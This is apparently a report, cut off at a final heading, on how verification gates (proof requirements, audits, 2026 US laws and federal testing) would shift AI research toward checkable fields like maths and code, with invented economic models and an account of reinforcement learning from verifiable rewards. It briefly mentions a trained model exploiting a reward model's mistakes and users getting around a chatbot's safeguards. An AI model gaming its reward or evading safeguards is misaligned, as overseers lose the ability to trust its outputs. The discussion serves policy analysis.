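# How verification-gated deployment would shift the direction of AI capability development

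## What a verification gate is and which ones AI faces

A verification gate is a rule or market condition that allows an AI system, or work it has produced, to be used only after it passes a check that others can rely on. Companies in other industries have faced such gates for decades. A drug company must satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it sells a new medicine, and an aircraft maker needs a certificate before its planes carry passengers. AI developers have mostly worked without them. The laboratories that train the largest models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have usually decided for themselves when a model was ready for release, and customers have decided how far to trust its answers.

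American legislators and officials began to change that in 2026. Gates may do more than catch dangerous models. A laboratory that can sell only what passes a check has a reason to work on whatever passes most easily. Computers can check mathematical proofs line by line, and much of programming too, but they can't check advice on raising a child that way. A strict gate might therefore draw research toward mathematics and code and away from work that depends on judgment. It might also slow progress in every area, or push customers to rewrite their tasks until a machine can grade them. Nobody has observed these effects directly, because no government or market has yet set up a general gate on whether AI outputs are correct. The evidence comes from training experiments, the record of other industries and economic models, and it matters which of these supports a given claim.

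### Three choices and two errors

The designer of a gate has to choose what it checks. It may check every output, as when a program examines each proof a model writes before anyone uses it. It may check the whole system, as when testers probe a new model for some weeks and, if satisfied, approve all its future outputs. Or it may check the developer's procedures, as when an auditor reads the company's safety manual, interviews the staff and reports whether they follow it. A developer can easily pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, a company with flawless procedures can sell a model that gives poor tax advice, and an audit of the procedures would not reveal the problem.

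A verifier is whatever does the checking, such as a proof checker, a test suite, a clinical trial, an auditor or an expert, and different verifiers establish different things. A formal proof covers every case that falls under the specification, which is the exact statement of what an output must satisfy. A test suite covers only the cases somebody thought to include. A trial yields a failure rate with a margin of error that is easy to underestimate. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles with no intervention from the test driver, and says its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But a car that fails once per million miles on average would still have a 37 percent chance of completing the trial without a failure, and an evaluator who wants 95 percent confidence can claim only a rate below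 about three per million. The figure also holds only for the conditions of the trial, and the paper notes that human drivers may grow more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them.

Gates also differ in what happens to a developer that fails. The strictest keep the product off the market. A milder gate allows its sale but denies the developer some legal protection that certified rivals have when a customer sues. Under a still milder one, the developer loses only the customers who insist on a certificate. A laboratory would plan its research around the threat of a ban, but it is much less likely to do so for a slightly better position in court. The American state laws of 2026 mostly offer no more than that.

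Any verifier passes some bad work and blocks some good work. In an invented example, a verifier checks 1,000 AI-written answers, 900 of them right, and passes 95 percent of the right answers and 20 percent of the wrong ones. Users then receive 855 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so the share of wrong answers falls from 10 percent to a little over 2 percent, and the developer loses 45 good answers. A stricter verifier that passes 70 percent of the right answers and 5 percent of the wrong ones brings the share of wrong answers below 1 percent but blocks 270 good answers.

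When bad work gets through, users suffer and complain. Blocking good work hurts the developer and the people who would have benefited, who never learn of it. The blocking error probably matters more for the direction of research, since a laboratory choosing between two fields will want to know how much of its good work would pass the check in each. In this report, an output is certifiable if a third party can confirm its quality at acceptable cost and with acceptably low rates of both errors.

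### A sorting routine and a lawsuit

The specification for a program that sorts a list of numbers has two requirements: the output must be in ascending order, and it must contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. A computer can instantly check any single output against these requirements, and a programmer can prove that the program meets them for every possible list. Competent people will not disagree about the verdict. Even so, the specification can be wrong. If it omits the second requirement, a program that always returns an empty list will pass, because an empty list counts as sorted. Dalrymple and colleagues count this gap between what people specify and what they intend among the central difficulties of AI safety, and they cite several studies that found it in existing systems.

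Suppose the customer is suing a former employer, has an offer of $200,000 and asks whether to take it. One lawyer estimates a 40 percent chance of winning $600,000 at trial and a trial cost of $80,000. That makes the trial worth $160,000, so she should settle. Another lawyer, equally competent, puts the chance at 55 percent, which makes the trial worth $250,000, and tells her to refuse. Nobody can look up which lawyer is right. The trial never happens if she settles, and even if she refuses and loses, 55 percent may still have been a sound estimate. A verifier could follow several hundred such cases and compare how each adviser's clients did, but that takes years, no two cases are alike, and some clients need the money now.

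Sorting belongs to a formal field, where people can define correctness exactly enough for a machine to check it. Settlement advice belongs to a judgment-heavy field, where competent people can disagree about quality or the outcome shows only late. Most work has some of each. A machine can confirm that the precedents in the lawyer's memo exist, that the filing deadline is right and that the arithmetic is correct. No proof about the sorting program can show whether the next programmer will understand the code. Tax returns fall in between, because the rates are exact but whether a particular dinner counted as business is arguable. The degree to which a task can be checked therefore varies, and it depends largely on which parts the verifier looks at.

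### Proposals to deploy only what carries a proof

The strictest proposals would require a machine-checkable proof before anything runs. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) bases its proposal on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. A program comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy certain specifications. The recipient checks the proof before running the program, and so does not need to trust whoever wrote either one. This is attractive when the author is a machine smarter than its users, because even a machine that could deceive people cannot prove a false theorem.

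Making such a program takes four steps: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing code that meets it, and proving that the code does so. Tegmark and Omohundro would have AI do every step except the specification, which humans would control with AI assistance. They would also build the check into hardware, so that graphics processors, drones and DNA synthesizers could not physically run anything that lacked a proof. They compare the policy to drug approval, with society agreeing on the standards and the hardware enforcing them automatically. They argue that the FDA's existence gives drug companies a reason to invest heavily in clinical trials, and they predict from this analogy that a proof requirement would draw industry money into AI safety.

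Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the programs people deploy under a gate of this kind will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) proposes that laboratories not deploy their most powerful networks, but use them to discover new algorithms and have them write out what they have learned as ordinary software with a proof attached. Tegmark calls this vericoding. A human writes the specification, the AI writes the code and the proof, and a checker of about 300 lines of Python confirms the proof. In the results Tegmark reported in November 2025, AI succeeded on 82 percent of tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44 percent in Rust and 27 percent in Lean. On the easier task of proving that existing code meets its specification, the success rate had risen from 68 to 96 percent in a year.

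Those rates also give a rough measure of the blocking error. Under a gate that accepted only Lean proofs, 73 percent of the tasks would have produced nothing deployable, even though a human had already written the specifications. The rates do not distinguish incorrect programs from correct programs that lack a proof, and Tegmark expected the rates to rise soon. Tasks for which nobody can write a specification pose a harder problem. Tegmark conjectures that as networks grow more intelligent, they will be able to convert a larger share of their knowledge into verified code. If the conjecture fails for settlement advice, for example, a proof gate would block even good advice.

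Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, propose something broader and somewhat looser. A "guaranteed safe" system needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification, which sets out what effects are acceptable. A verifier must then supply a guarantee that the system meets the specification, given the world model. The guarantee may be a proof, a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation or, where neither is available, an estimate that converges on such a bound as computing power increases. Dalrymple and colleagues don't consider testing alone an adequate substitute, because testers miss things. Evaluators spent several months on ChatGPT, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade,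 and that better theory later brought the rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

Some researchers doubt that anyone could supply such guarantees for a highly capable system. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suspects that a proof about a real machine might lose its relevance the next time physicists revise their theories, and that any design that could be proved safe in advance would need an infeasible amount of computation. These are strong objections to proofs about the world at large, but they barely apply to a sorting routine, whose specification involves nothing outside the computer. A proof gate is therefore most credible for systems that were already easy to check.

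*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which an AI must prove that each answer complies with a published rule. A named authority publishes a rule φ that a computer can always decide, and an input x and output y comply exactly when φ(x, y) = 1. The AI returns its answer with a proof of compliance, which an independent validator checks. Before acting on the answer, the user records a cryptographic commitment to the question, the rule, the answer and the proof in a ledger that nobody can rewrite, and reveals the proof only in an audit. Avni and colleagues have working versions for tax computation, autonomous vehicle compliance and transparency in recommendations. They acknowledge that the scheme doesn't cover free-form prose and doesn't check whether the inputs are authentic or the rule is correct. A forged receipt could therefore lead to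 a false tax return with a valid proof, and a lawyer's advice on whether to settle a case would be out of scope.

A gate can be demanding without requiring proof. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (2026) argues that permission to use AI in sensitive domains should depend on checks that each cover one domain, that outsiders can repeat and that regulators can revoke, whether or not anyone can explain the model's internals. Medical or legal advice could in principle pass such a gate, but people would first have to agree on a measure of good advice, and the example of the two lawyers shows how hard that is.

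### The checks that exist in late 2026

No American law enacted by December 2026 resembles a proof gate. Most of the new schemes check for hazards or examine a company's procedures, and do not check whether a model's answers are right.

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring any kind of check. Under an act that Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor examines whether the developer complies with the act's rules on safety frameworks, which are the developer's own published protocols for managing catastrophic risks (DLA Piper, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the audit, and no state body has an explicit right to see the rest. The act's one condition on deployment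 is clerical. To operate a frontier model in Illinois, a developer must have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid a fee.

California's SB 813 was much closer to a gate when it began. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a first version that gave developers civil immunity for harms from any AI that a designated private body had certified. A later draft, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), offered a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, meaning a court would assume the developer had been careful unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. In August 2026, legislators dropped a planned state commission and its safety standards and made clear that no developer needs an audit to deploy, changes that the software industry group BSA welcomed. Under the text that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit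 is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The state has until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria for its "independent verification organizations", and the audits concern internal controls and processes.

A companion law, AB 1405, does contain a hard gate, but it applies to the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of this kind without joining a state registry and meeting its independence standards. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the two laws were a first step toward a system with more required or expected audits. She may well be right, but neither law commits the state to such a system.

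Connecticut's law gives developers a small legal benefit if their models pass verification. Governor Ned Lamont announced on June 2, 2026 that he had signed it (*Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections*, 2026). The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) sets up a pilot from July 2027 to June 2030 with at most five verification organizations. Each organization that applies proposes which risks it will check, what level of risk is acceptable and how to measure it. A developer whose model passes can cite the result in court, but only when a private party, not the state's attorney general, sues over injury or property damage, and only for the risk that the verifier examined. The act also requires procedures for reassessing a model after a material change to its training data or intended use, which is awkward because developers update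 their products all the time. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this approach, expects companies to volunteer because of the evidence rule and a seal of approval. Virginia has so far only ordered a study of such organizations, in a law whose signing Fathom (2026) announced on April 13.

The federal government has moved closer to deciding which models reach the public, though its testing scheme is formally voluntary. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). A June executive order added the possibility of government access for up to 30 days before release (Skadden, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency determines which models the scheme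 covers, and officials may classify the benchmarks used for that decision (Fortune, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). The tests measure how well a model can hack (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). The White House settled the details of the tests in August but had not published the framework by September 10, according to CBS News (2026).

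The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only. The June order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing. But ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration reportedly cleared a broad launch on July 8. That is an approval lag of about twelve days, measured from a working product to the verdict that allows its sale or use. The Center is an advocacy group and a sharp critic of the administration, and reads the export controls as an implicit threat to every other developer. Even without that reading, a company planning a release in the summer of 2026 had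 to account for a possible refusal.

A separate White House accord, which President Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed on September 29, again relies on procedures. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists its main promises: internal controls, an independent auditor to assess them, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, but the audits themselves have no deadline (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, has been in force since 2024 and sets binding rules for high-risk AI systems, including transparency requirements (CGTN, 2026).

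An audit of procedures costs a laboratory about the same whether it is training a model to prove theorems or to comfort grieving people, so there is little reason to expect such audits to tilt research toward either. A hacking test could even push in the opposite direction from an output gate. Customers may pay extra for code because they can check it, but writing software draws on the same skills as finding and exploiting its flaws, and a model that excels at hacking is the one most likely to be held in government testing while its rivals are on sale. This is an inference from the design of the rules, and nobody has measured the effect.

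## How a gate changes which research pays

A gate on outputs changes what a laboratory can expect to earn from each line of research. A small model shows how much this could shift a research budget, and when the shift would reverse.

For each field i, let V_i be the value of a success to the laboratory, q_i the chance that the product passes the check, T_i the approval lag in years, and r the rate at which the laboratory discounts income for each year of waiting. The payoff weight of the field is

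a_i = V_i × q_i × (1 + r)^(−T_i)

For example, at a 20 percent discount rate, a product worth $100 million with a 50 percent chance of passing and a one-year wait has a weight of about $42 million.

Research also has diminishing returns, since people tend to try their best ideas first. Suppose that spending x_i on a field returns a_i√x_i, so that a laboratory has to quadruple its spending to double its return. It earns the most when the last dollar brings in the same amount in both fields. That last dollar brings in a_i/(2√x_i), and setting this equal for the formal field F and the judgment-heavy field J gives

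x_F / x_J = (a_F / a_J)²

Because of the square, budgets respond strongly. If the weight of the formal field doubles relative to the other, its relative budget quadruples.

### An invented laboratory with 100 to spend

Every number in this example is invented. A laboratory divides a budget of 100 between a formal field, where a success is worth 1, and a judgment-heavy field, where a success is worth 2. Without a gate, it can immediately sell whatever works, so the weights are 1 and 2. The laboratory spends 20 on the formal field and 80 on the judgment-heavy field, and its total payoff is √20 + 2√80, or about 22.4.

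Now suppose a regulator introduces a gate. Formal products pass 95 percent of the time and wait three months for a verdict, while judgment-heavy products pass 40 percent of the time and wait two years. At a discount rate of 20 percent, the formal field's weight falls from 1 to 0.91 and the judgment-heavy field's weight falls from 2 to 0.56. The best split now gives the formal field about 73 percent of the budget, and the total payoff falls to about 10.6.

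Most of the shift comes from the pass rates. The formal share would be 59 percent with the same pass rates and no lag, and 32 percent with the same lags and every product passing. Lags matter more to a laboratory with a higher discount rate. Under the full gate, the formal share is 63 percent at a discount rate of 5 percent and 82 percent at a rate of 40 percent. A company whose models go out of date within a year probably behaves as though its discount rate were high.

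Moving its money gives the laboratory a payoff of 10.6 under the gate, compared with 9.0 if it had kept spending 20 and 80. But the payoff includes only the laboratory's own income, not the benefit to clients of avoiding the bad legal advice that the gate blocked. The fall from 22.4 to 10.6 therefore does not show that society is worse off.

A gate that is equally strict for both fields lowers the payoff without changing how the laboratory divides its spending. Suppose that formal products, too, passed only 40 percent of the time and waited two years. Both weights would be multiplied by 0.28 and the payoff would fall to 6.2, but the laboratory would still spend 20 on formal products and 80 on judgment-heavy ones. A much milder gate can change the direction of research more if it treats the fields differently. If judgment-heavy products passed 70 percent of the time after six months, and formal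 products 95 percent of the time after three months, the payoff would be 15.7 and the formal share would rise to 34 percent. Whether a gate redirects research therefore depends more on how its pass rates and lags differ across fields than on its average strictness.

These percentages depend heavily on the assumption that returns grow with the square root of spending. If returns diminish faster, with the fourth root of spending, the same gate raises the formal share from 28 to 66 percent. If they diminish more slowly, with spending to the power of three quarters, the share rises from 6 to 88 percent. The gate raises the formal share in each case, but the 73 percent figure is not a forecast.

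### Fees, transfer and customers who already check

If a verifier charges for each submission, the developer pays for failures as well as successes. At the pass rates above, that averages about 1.05 fees per approved product in the formal field and 2.5 in the judgment-heavy one. A flat fee is also harder to recover on products with few customers. It would take a much smaller fee to discourage a counseling tool for people with a rare disease than to discourage a coding assistant.

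Checking can use up the research budget. *Regulation and Responsible Innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2025) models a firm that can investigate its product's harms early, but only with resources it would otherwise spend on innovation. In this model, it is not always efficient for the firm to investigate early, and in some cases the regulator must bear the whole burden. If a public agency paid for the checks on judgment-heavy AI products, developers would have one less reason to abandon those products, although the low pass rate and the long wait would remain.

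The example also treats the two fields as separate, but a model that gets better at proofs may also get better at reasoning about a lawsuit. A transfer parameter can represent this, running from 0, if nothing carries over, to 1, if a gain in one field brings an equal gain in the other. Transfer from formal to judgment-heavy work gives the laboratory another reason to favor the formal field, so it spends even more of its budget there. But people who want legal advice lose less from this shift, because some of the gains from formal research also improve legal advice. If transfer were complete, the split of the budget would hardly matter to them. Training experiments are needed to measure how much carries over.

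The starting point of 20 and 80 may also be unrealistic, since customers do some checking without any law. *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024) points out that the direction of a technology depends on market incentives as well as regulation. A client who can't tell good advice from bad will pay less for both. In that case V_J is already low before any regulation, and a trustworthy certificate could raise it. To keep the formal share at 20 percent under the invented gate, a certified success in the judgment-heavy field would have to be worth about 6.5, more than three times its original value. A certificate alone probably wouldn't raise the price that much, but other things could raise it too.

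### When scarcity pulls research back

If a gate keeps most AI-written legal advice off the market, the advice that passes becomes scarce, and clients may bid up its price. The example so far leaves this out by holding V fixed. The theory of directed technical change, the standard treatment of this problem, describes how prices and market size steer research toward one technology or another.

*Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) identifies two main forces that influence which technologies inventors develop. The market-size effect favors technologies that work with abundant resources, because more people can use those technologies. The price effect favors technologies that work with scarce resources, because their output sells for more. Acemoglu's examples come mostly from labor. The theory can explain why technical change in the later twentieth century favored skilled workers, whose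 numbers had grown, and why many new technologies of the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries favored unskilled workers.

A verification gate sets the two forces against each other by shrinking the market for AI judgment and raising the price of the judgment developers can still sell. Which force is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily buyers replace one kind of output with the other. At an elasticity of 3, a 1 percent rise in the relative price of judgment-heavy output makes buyers cut its relative quantity by 3 percent. Below 1, they cut it by less than 1 percent, and economists call the two outputs complements. For example, a software company needs both correct code and sound decisions about which product to build. Once it has plenty of code, more code is worth little without better decisions.

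The invented laboratory can show how much this matters. Assume that many laboratories compete, and that buyers discount late output at the same rate as the laboratories do. The gate multiplies the weight of the formal field by 0.91 and that of the judgment-heavy field by 0.28, so it favors the formal field by a factor M of about 3.3. A shift of research toward the formal field makes judgment scarcer, which raises its price and draws some of the research back. When this settles, the split is

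x_F / x_J = ¼ × M^(2(σ − 1)/(σ + 1))

With a very large elasticity, prices hardly move and the formal share is 73 percent, as before. At an elasticity of 3, the share is 45 percent. At exactly 1, the two forces cancel and the share stays at the original 20 percent. At 0.5, it falls to 10 percent, so the gate has shifted research toward the field it obstructs.

This is a serious problem for the simple prediction that gates favor mathematics and code, because the direction of the shift is uncertain without an estimate of the elasticity. One reason to doubt the most extreme reversals is that people can give legal advice too, and a gate on AI does not apply to them. If clients can hire a human lawyer for the equivalent of 4 in the example, they won't pay 6.5 for certified AI advice. With the price held at 4, the formal share settles at 40 percent. Human professionals would limit the price effect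 in law, medicine and teaching in this way, at least until customers want more of this work than people can supply. A high price also doesn't help in a field where the gate passes almost nothing, because laboratories there have almost nothing to sell.

### Catalini, Hui and Wu on work that nobody can afford to check

All of this assumes that a gate exists. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) mostly studies an economy without one, in which firms decide for themselves how much AI work to check. It argues that cheap AI labor will leave human checking as the main limit on growth. The argument does not depend on a precise threshold for artificial general intelligence (AGI).

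Their model compares two costs for each task. They rank tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate, and the cost of automating task i is i/K, where K combines computing power and accumulated knowledge. This cost falls as K grows. The cost of verifying the result is

c_H(i) = w × t(i) / S

Here w is the expert's wage, t(i) is the time until the true outcome is known, and S is the expert's stock of experience. A programmer sees a compiler error within milliseconds, while an investor in a new company may wait years to learn whether the investment was sound. Catalini and colleagues count the whole wait as a cost, even if the expert spends only an hour reading, because the expert remains responsible while an error could still come to light. Experience reduces the cost, since a veteran can often foresee the outcome. But veterans also charge more, and if their wages rise faster than their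 experience, hiring more experienced experts makes verification more expensive.

Firms automate a task when a machine costs less than the human wage. They can afford to verify it when checking costs less than a budget B, the most they would pay for safety on that task. These two conditions divide all work into four zones. The zone names come from Catalini and colleagues, and the examples are only illustrations.

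| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to verify? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial Zone | Yes | Yes | A sorting routine |
| Runaway Risk Zone | Yes | No | Advice on settling a lawsuit |
| Human Artisan Zone | No | Yes | Repairing a leaking pipe |
| Pure Tacit Zone | No | No | Leading a peace negotiation |

The measurability gap is the share of tasks that machines can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that these shares are 50 and 40 percent, so the gap is 10 percentage points. If computing power then doubles and nothing else changes, machines can cheaply do every task in the model, and the gap grows to 60 points.

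The gap can understate the danger because the two groups of tasks may only partly overlap. In the first case, if just 25 percent of tasks were both cheap to automate and affordable to verify, another 25 percent would lie in the Runaway Risk Zone, even though the gap is only 10 points. Catalini and colleagues recognize this and note that the gap can even be negative when many tasks are easy to verify but hard to automate.

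Catalini and colleagues warn that firms will deploy AI in the Runaway Risk Zone anyway. Suppose that checking a batch of AI advice costs $40,000 and would prevent $100,000 of expected harm. Society gains if the firm checks. But if the firm would bear only 30 percent of the harm, checking saves it $30,000 but costs $40,000, so it skips the check. Rivals that skip it can charge less, and customers who can't see the difference will buy from them. Catalini and colleagues expect the unverified work to satisfy whatever measurements firms do take, while undetected errors accumulate.

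A gate makes the check mandatory. Without one, a laboratory can sell unchecked advice immediately, as in the first version of the invented example. Some of the judgment-heavy research that a gate drives out may therefore have been profitable only because other people bore the losses. Catalini and colleagues do see some market discipline. In their account, the first popular uses of AI were chat, images and short pieces of code because people could check the results within seconds. But they expect firms to become less careful as tasks get longer and checking gets expensive.

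Their theory also includes an opposing effect. As measurable work becomes cheap, they expect profits to move to whatever remains scarce, including research with distant payoffs, reliable records of outcomes, and companies willing to insure AI work. They advise investors to fund what nobody can yet measure. This shift in profits resembles Acemoglu's price effect, and it would make judgment-heavy research more attractive if developers found a way to certify the results.

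Catalini and colleagues have not tested their theory against data. In the core model, they take the wage, the verification budget and the growth of computing power as given, and do not solve for how these would affect one another. They only sketch the extensions on liability and verification markets, and leave the full treatment to a later version. They cite evidence that fits parts of the theory, such as a 16 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. That finding bears on their worry that fewer juniors will become experts, but it does not measure the gap between what machines can do and what people can verify.

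Catalini and colleagues' conclusions depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that human time limits verification. They reclassify any check that a machine can perform, such as a unit test, as ordinary execution, so the verification that remains is human almost by definition. They acknowledge that checking can be far easier than doing, as with mathematical proofs, but their model does not explain how fast people can make difficult checks easy. The second assumption is that an AI checker will share blind spots with the AI system it checks, which they represent with a penalty that they assume to be much larger than 1. Shared blind spots are a reasonable worry, but the size of the penalty is an empirical question, and it would presumably be smaller for a checker built differently from the system it checks.

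### Making companies pay for harm afterwards

Catalini and colleagues are clearer about remedies. If the firm in the example had to pay for all $100,000 of harm, it would spend the $40,000 on checking. In their terms, liability raises the verification budget B, so more tasks can be checked. A government could therefore omit the gate and rely on the courts to make companies careful.

*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) examines when this works better than restrictions imposed beforehand. The model has two competing technologies, A and B, and a fixed number of scientists who choose between them in each of two periods. A breakthrough raises a technology's value by a fixed amount. Each technology has a probability of at most one half of harming third parties, and people can discover the harm only by using the technology. Gans focuses on harm larger than the value of one breakthrough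 but smaller than the value of two.

Suppose that a breakthrough is worth 10 and the harm is 15. Technology A has had one breakthrough, and its users have discovered that it is harmful. Using it now costs society 5 on balance. After a second breakthrough it would be worth 20, and using it would bring a net gain of 5. The government has four options:

- It can ban further research on A. Scientists move to B, but firms go on using A in its present, harmful state. This is the worst of the four.
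- It can ban the use of A. The scientists still move to B, and the harm stops. But nobody has any reason to seek the second breakthrough that would make A worth using.
- It can tax each use of A by 15. Firms stop using A for now, since it is worth only 10 to them, but scientists can still profit from improving it. Gans proves that this is at least as good as a ban on use.
- It can make companies pay for whatever harm occurs. This has the same effect on A as the tax, and it also affects B, whose users know that they may have to pay if B proves harmful. With a 25 percent chance of harm, they would expect to pay 3.75 if they could cover the full amount. Gans proves that liability is at least as good as the tax.

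Liability outperforms the tax largely because Gans restricts the tax to known harm, considering it politically difficult to tax a technology that nobody has yet shown to be harmful. Under this tax, users of B ignore the risk they create, and too few scientists work on improving A. A tax on expected harm, covering B as well as A, could achieve the best outcome under some further assumptions.

The ranking also depends on the size of the harm and on companies' ability to pay. If the harm exceeds the value of two breakthroughs, then in Gans's model no further progress can justify using a harmful technology, and the case for bans becomes stronger. If the harm is smaller than the value of one breakthrough, there is no reason to ban anything. Gans caps companies' payments at the value the technology creates, so the users of B in the example could pay at most 10 of the 15 and would use B too much.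 Liability still does at least as well as the tax under this cap, but Gans assumes that courts can hold both the provider and the user of a technology liable. If courts can hold only one of them liable, the cap is more restrictive. Gans first claimed that liability and similar instruments outperform advance restrictions in "most scenarios", but changed "most" to "many" in a later version of the paper.

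The four options do not include a verification gate. The closest is the ban on use, which a gate would lift for products that pass. In the main version of the model, only use reveals harm, so a test before release would be useless. When Gans lets research reveal harm as well, there is a case for caution and early testing. The ranking is therefore weak evidence against a gate for software, where testers can find many faults before anyone relies on the product. It is stronger evidence against a gate for judgment-heavy products, whose faults may take years of use to appear.

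Liability is also hardest to apply to these products. A client who settled a lawsuit on an AI's advice would struggle to prove that the advice harmed her, because the case never went to trial. A company selling such advice might therefore expect to pay for only a small part of the damage. Liability would then leave judgment-heavy research more profitable than a gate would, but partly because companies would not pay for most of the harm.

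Gans also finds that when the leading technology may be harmful, a government can do better by putting more scientists on it than by spreading research evenly, because the extra research can make the technology valuable enough to justify the harm. Markets tend to put too many scientists on the leading technology, because each scientist looks at the average return in a field and ignores how joining it affects everyone else's chances. This problem does not arise for the invented laboratory, because square-root returns keep average and marginal returns in the same proportion, so rival laboratories would divide the total budget exactly as a single one does. With other kinds of returns, competition could exaggerate the tilt that a gate creates.

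Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, reach a conclusion more favorable to checks before release. They argue that taxes on harm fall short when developers and the regulator hold different beliefs about the risks, since the regulator can't observe what developers expect. Their regulator decides whether to allow immediate release or to require an experiment in a sandbox, a restricted setting where people can try the system safely. It uses the experiment's results to choose between public release and withdrawal. This is close to a verification gate, except that the regulator can release some systems without an experiment.

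Liability and a waiting period can also work together. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank and an attacker who both search the bank's software for flaws. Early access to an AI model gives the bank time to repair what it finds before the attacker can start. Liability makes the bank work harder during that time, but the attacker expects the repairs and hurries too. Partial liability can therefore be better than full liability, particularly when the head start is short. Depending on the costs, the best policy may be to withhold the model, stage its release or release it at once. Even staged release adds to a laboratory's approval lag T, which lowers the payoff from models that are good at finding software flaws.

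## Why AI training already favors tasks a computer can check

The invented laboratory could improve a judgment-heavy product as easily as a formal one, so only the gate drew it toward the formal field. Real laboratories already get more improvement for their training money in formal fields, even without a gate, because one of their main training methods, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), needs a program that can check each answer. Such programs are much easier to write for mathematics and code than for legal advice.

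### One round of training

RLVR starts with a language model that has learned to imitate human text. Suppose the next problem asks what remainder 7^100 leaves on division by 13. The answer is 9. One round of training then goes as follows:

1. The model writes eight solutions. It picks its words partly at random, so the solutions differ.
2. A program compares each final answer with 9 and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Suppose two of the eight match.
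3. The training algorithm subtracts the average reward, 0.25, from each reward. The right solutions now score +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write solutions like the right ones and less likely to write solutions like the wrong ones. Then it moves on to the next problem.

The program checks only the final answer, so a lucky guess earns the same reward as sound reasoning. If all eight solutions are right, or all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI in 2026, found that laboratories therefore want tasks of medium difficulty. Several interviewees asked for a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 percent, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a pass rate of 2 percent, the chance of at least one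 success is only 15 percent in eight attempts but 92 percent in 128. Hard problems therefore need many attempts, and a person or program has to grade each one.

### What a grade costs

Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents of computing time and a laboratory has $10,000 to spend on one field (both figures are invented). In mathematics, checking an attempt costs almost nothing, so the laboratory gets about 200,000 graded attempts. In legal advice, a lawyer who charges $200 an hour needs 15 minutes to grade one attempt. Each grade therefore costs $50, and the laboratory gets about 200 graded attempts, which take 50 hours of the lawyer's time.

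The lawyer's grades are also less reliable. If each lawyer can tell good advice from bad 75 percent of the time, the laboratory needs a majority vote of nine lawyers to be right 95 percent of the time. That raises the price to $450 and leaves the laboratory with 22 graded attempts. This assumes that the nine make their mistakes independently. If they all share a wrong belief about juries, hiring more of them won't help.

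A laboratory can spend less on human grading by training a reward model on human preferences. The reward model can then score millions of answers that no program can check exactly. But it also learns the human graders' mistakes, and the model trained on its scores may learn to exploit them.

Exact checks also cost money, since somebody must write each problem and its grader. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the cost at $200 to $2,000 per task. However, the laboratory pays it only once per task and can then run as many attempts as it likes. At $1,000 per task and 1,000 attempts on each, the $10,000 would still buy about 9,500 graded attempts, nearly 50 times as many as if a single lawyer did the grading.

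In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, the policy analyst Helen Toner argues that developers trained their reasoning models so heavily on mathematics and code mainly because answers in those fields can be graded at scale. With automatic grading, the amount of training depends mostly on computing power, which the leading companies have been adding quickly. Toner also mentions that code was already a lucrative product and that AI companies employ plenty of people who understand it. Both would be reasons to favor code even if it were hard to check.

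### Verifier's law

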